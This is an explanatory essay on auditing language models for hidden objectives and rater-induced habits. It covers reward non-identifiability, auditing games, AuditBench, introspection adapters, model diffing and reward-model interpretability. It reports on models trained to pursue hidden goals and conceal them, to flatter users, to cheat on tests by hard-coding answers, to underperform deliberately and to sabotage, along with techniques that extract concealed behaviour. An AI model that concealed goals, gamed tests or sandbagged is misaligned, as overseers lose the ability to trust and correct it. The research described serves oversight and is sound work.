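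Arena has released some of its votes, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses two public sets of them, from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. Arena's voters chose to use the site and volunteered their judgments, so their conventions may differ from those of a company's paid raters. Arena's data and Anthropic's differ on refusals, which is a reason not to treat one as a substitute for the other.

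For most commercial chatbots, only the developer has the labels. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward because it could compare its own training outputs and their scores, while outsiders have to work from the finished model. A company could run these tools on its private data and publish the recovered rules without releasing any comparisons. However, several lists of rules can fit the same rater choices, and the company could publish the most flattering one. An outside auditor with confidential access could test the published list on comparisons the company had not used to produce it, and ask raters to judge new pairs for which the competing rules predict different choices.

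## Can a convention be recovered from the trained model alone?

Someone with only the trained model can query it as often as they like and may learn to predict its answers, which is the easiest level of recovery. Identifying the model's objective, if it has one, is much harder, and more queries won't necessarily help.

### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why. They were writing about people, but their argument applies to other agents too. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

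p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. Suppose a chatbot always gives the US hotline number. At least three explanations fit:

- It wants to give the number, and it does what it wants most.
- It wants to avoid giving the number, and it does what it wants least.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces the number anyway.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that odd pairs like these are among the simplest available, because a short program can construct them from the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation also gives one about as simple. To choose between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions that can't be learned from its behaviour.

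Knowing how a model was trained helps an auditor narrow down the explanations for its behavior. RLHF makes highly rewarded replies more common, so the second explanation of the hotline behavior is unlikely. But knowing the training method isn't enough to tell the first explanation from the third, that is, a goal from a habit.

Even if an auditor knows how an agent chooses, several reward functions may fit its choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. A better analysis of the same data can't remove this ambiguity.

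Some of this ambiguity is harmless. One example is potential shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, Φ gives each situation a score, and γ is the discount on later rewards. A self-driving car might gain points for getting closer to its destination and lose them for moving away. Over a whole journey these points cancel out, apart from an amount that depends on where the car started, so they don't change the best route. An auditor who only wants to predict the route doesn't need to know whether the reward includes these points.

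Other differences matter only when the environment changes. If something can't happen in the training environment, its reward can take any value without affecting the best policy there. Suppose one car has learned to wait while a school bus's stop arm is out, and another has learned to wait while the bus's red lights are flashing. If the arm is out exactly when the lights are flashing throughout training, both cars will wait at the same times there.

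| Bus | Car that follows the arm | Car that follows the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Arm out, lights flashing | Waits | Waits |
| Arm in, lights off | Drives on | Drives on |
| Arm jammed shut, lights flashing | Drives on | Waits |

If every bus in testing works properly, the cars behave identically. Even if one bus in 10,000 has a jammed arm, a random sample of 10,000 encounters has a 37 per cent chance of including none. A tester could tell the rules apart with a single staged encounter, but would first have to think of a jammed arm, which is the difficult part. A test can also go out of date. Waymo's priority-vehicle rule, for example, did harm only after another part of the software changed.

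### An audit of a planted objective

Researchers test how well auditors do in practice by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know the objective to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025. They trained a model to serve the supposed biases of reward models, whether or not this helped the user.

All 52 of these biases were invented. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them. For example, the model learned that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate, and answers that give the atomic number of any chemical element they mention. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an open replica based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The replica's developers instilled the objective with invented documents and examples of the behaviour,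 then used preference training to stop the model from disclosing it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the original audit found the objective. Kocher and colleagues note that teams could spend tens of researcher-hours on the task and still fail. In one technique introduced in the audit, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model trained to keep a secret when it speaks as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as someone else. The audit also used plain text completion, in which the model continues a passage without any chat format.

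The developers held some biases back from direct training to see whether the objective would extend to them. One was that Spanish answers score higher if they include a word for a colour. Kocher and colleagues ran the replica on Spanish or multilingual text and found that its training had made colour words more likely. Shenoy and colleagues got the replica to describe one of the held-back biases. Neither result would be expected if the model had learned only a separate habit for each trained bias. The results suggest that it had learned something more general about getting high scores from reward models, though a model can know about a bias without pursuing a high score.

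Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a July 2025 post about the work, and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were key to success, and outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial chatbot. The researchers had used this challenge while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

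### Audits of many models

One planted objective is too few to compare auditing methods reliably, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. The set has four models for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour.

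The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could make ten guesses about each model, and an audit succeeded if at least one guess was right. The table gives some of the results, averaged over all 56 models.

| What the auditor could use | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Chat and system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | The model's internal activity | 22.3% |
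| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words were fixed | Control of how a reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages written as the user | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many plain text completions | Control of the chat format | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the improvement came from the variety of prompts and not from special access alone. Steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes, did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

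Good evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input format of programming contests, which hinted at the cheating, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the clue.

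AuditBench's success rates don't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm, because every model in it has something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless ones. But five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

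### Models that describe their own training

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make models better at reporting what they had learned. They trained each of nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single introspection adapter, a small set of added weights that makes any of these copies describe its habit when asked. They also attached the adapter to models they had not used to train it. The method requires the weights of the model being investigated, and the adapter works only for models trained from the same starting model.

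An auditor with the adapter succeeded on 59 per cent of AuditBench audits. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 per cent for plain text completions, so the adapter's lead may be only about one percentage point.

With the adapter, the replica of Anthropic's model described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it. But its output never stated that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to work out what connected those 16 biases.

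The adapter can also produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models trained to deliberately do badly on certain tests, 33.0 per cent of the responses described such behaviour, compared with 15.8 per cent of the responses from comparable models without that training. A report from the adapter is therefore a lead to check by testing the model.

It also matters when the model learned the habit. In a smaller experiment, the adapter elicited correct descriptions of two habits in 22 and 26 per cent of responses when the habits were added after the adapter's training, but in only 8 and 10 per cent when the starting model already had them. An auditor using this method might therefore miss a convention that was already present in the model used to train the adapter.

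In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to changes that may have been unintended. They collected 213 publicly shared models that other people had trained further, often for purposes unrelated to safety. Using 1,523 test prompts, they measured whether each model had become more or less likely to comply with harmful requests than the model it came from. An adapter trained to describe these shifts also worked on new models and on types of harm not covered in its training.

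This is closer to the problem of undocumented conventions, which also change a model without anyone planning it. But the researchers could train the adapter only because they had already decided to measure harmful compliance. The adapter would not reveal that a model had come to favour US phone numbers.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Someone who has a model from both before and after a stage of training can look for what changed. Kocher and colleagues do this with the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). With their recommended settings, the method works as follows:

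1. Take 1,000 passages of ordinary text and look at the first 30 positions in each.
2. At each position, list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most during training.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and keep the most frequent ones.

The text used to compare the two versions of a model need not be related to the training. In the replica of Anthropic's model, "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, were among the most frequently boosted tokens. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Their method doesn't require access to the model's internal activity, but it does require complete token scores from both versions, which outsiders seldom have for a commercial chatbot.

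An auditor can use a token to decide where to look, but cannot learn the rule from it. The token "Kotlin", for example, is not enough to work out that the model believed reward models penalise one particular feature of Kotlin code. Some matches may also be coincidences. With 52 biases to choose from, a common word such as "math" or "population" has a fair chance of fitting one, so a less common word such as "chocolate" is much stronger evidence.

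Other methods compare two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested one that uses a language model to describe the differences and another that uses a sparse autoencoder. Both detected that a version of Qwen had learned to give harmful advice, but missed that a version of Gemma, a Google model, had learned to assume its users were women. Both also found undocumented differences between a preview and a stable release of Google's Gemini. An outsider can therefore detect that a chatbot has changed between releases, but would still need to find out whether raters contributed to the change.

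A feature found in the newer model may not come from its latest training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a way to check. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue its training on the original model with the new data, on the newer model with the old data, and on the newer model with the new data. Features that appear only when the newer model is combined with the new data probably come from the latest training.

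### Reading a reward model

If raters' conventions reach a chatbot through a reward model, an auditor might look for them in the reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten public reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models based on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers each, and those based on Gemma scored about 256,000.

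Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The one based on Gemma scored variations of "love" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words often appeared in replies that raters had rejected as unsafe. If so, raters who marked down hateful text may have trained the models to mark down any mention of the people it targeted.

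Such differences may come from the original language models rather than from different raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions favoured words about relationships. The original language models differed in the same way before any reward training. The gap narrowed with more preference data, but offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. An auditor who found "freedom" at the top of one reward model's list would therefore probably be wrong to attribute the ranking to its raters.

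An auditor can do something similar without a reward model by comparing two chatbots. The earlier formula for the best policy under RLHF can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn one model, π₀, into another, π:

r(reply) = β × log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) + a constant for each prompt

This formula, used directly, gives too much weight to replies that neither model would write. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 20 to 40 per cent has one of only 0.69. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The first token scores about 0.000003 and the second about 0.2, which better reflects what a user would notice.

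Comparing a small Gemma model with a small Llama model in this way gave "Freedom" the highest implied reward and "Love" nearly the lowest. But Llama was not made by rewarding Gemma for saying "freedom". The formula yields an implied reward for almost any pair of models, so finding one does not show that a rater or a goal caused the difference.

Testing for a specific suspected bias is more reliable. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as preferences for particular models' styles. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases that nobody has listed in advance. From 50 pairs of replies scored by one reward model, it identified six suspicious patterns, including a preference for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.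 Three reward models retrained using these patterns became more resistant to such cues and largely kept their general accuracy. This is good evidence that the patterns described something the models were using, though it doesn't show where they learned it.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Most of these success rates come from models whose behaviours researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose problems arose naturally. Training on a single narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas ordinary training mixes thousands of influences. Kocher and colleagues tried to allow for this by diluting the planted material with up to twice as much ordinary text. Their method still beat an earlier one, but a real convention could make up a far smaller share of the training data.

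AuditBench offers some evidence on how much the method of planting affects auditors' success. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. They succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Raters' conventions reach a model through examples and scores, and rarely through documents that describe them, so the lower rate is probably the better guide to how often auditors could recover them.

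Planting a behaviour may also damage the model in ways that affect an audit. In June 2026, critics tested a range of published models with planted behaviours and found that they generally followed instructions less well than the models they came from. Some of AuditBench's additional models, based on Qwen 3 14B, also leaked their training material. When the critics ran them without the usual system prompt, 15.2 per cent of replies mentioned the fictional assistant or company from the training documents. In a sample of those replies, 41 per cent were unrelated to the user's question, and about half of the unrelated replies also described the planted behaviour.

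Leaks like these make an audit easier, and a tool that relies on them might fail on a model without them. Damage can also make an audit harder. When the two comparison methods missed the Gemma model's assumption about its users, they instead reported that the model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes unfinished.

A related criticism was that a Qwen model often failed to use its reasoning format correctly after the training. One of AuditBench's developers replied that this was probably because the team had trained the Qwen models in a format without reasoning, and that the main results came from the Llama models. This is a reasonable answer to that criticism, but it does not address the leaks. Another researcher thought the models were still good assistants but that their planted habits were too conspicuous, which may be the more serious flaw in models used to judge an auditing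 tool.

In one respect, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models not to admit to the behaviour, because many readily did so at first. Developers would not train a chatbot to conceal a convention they didn't know about. However, a model that has picked up a slight preference from thousands of comparisons may be unable to report it, because it may never have learned to describe it.

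A fairer test would use an accidental habit whose source researchers have since traced. One candidate is inventing web links, a habit that models picked up from OLMo 3's preference data. Auditors could receive versions of the model from before and after preference training, without the data or any hint of what to look for. Researchers could then check the auditors' findings against the comparisons that produced the habit.
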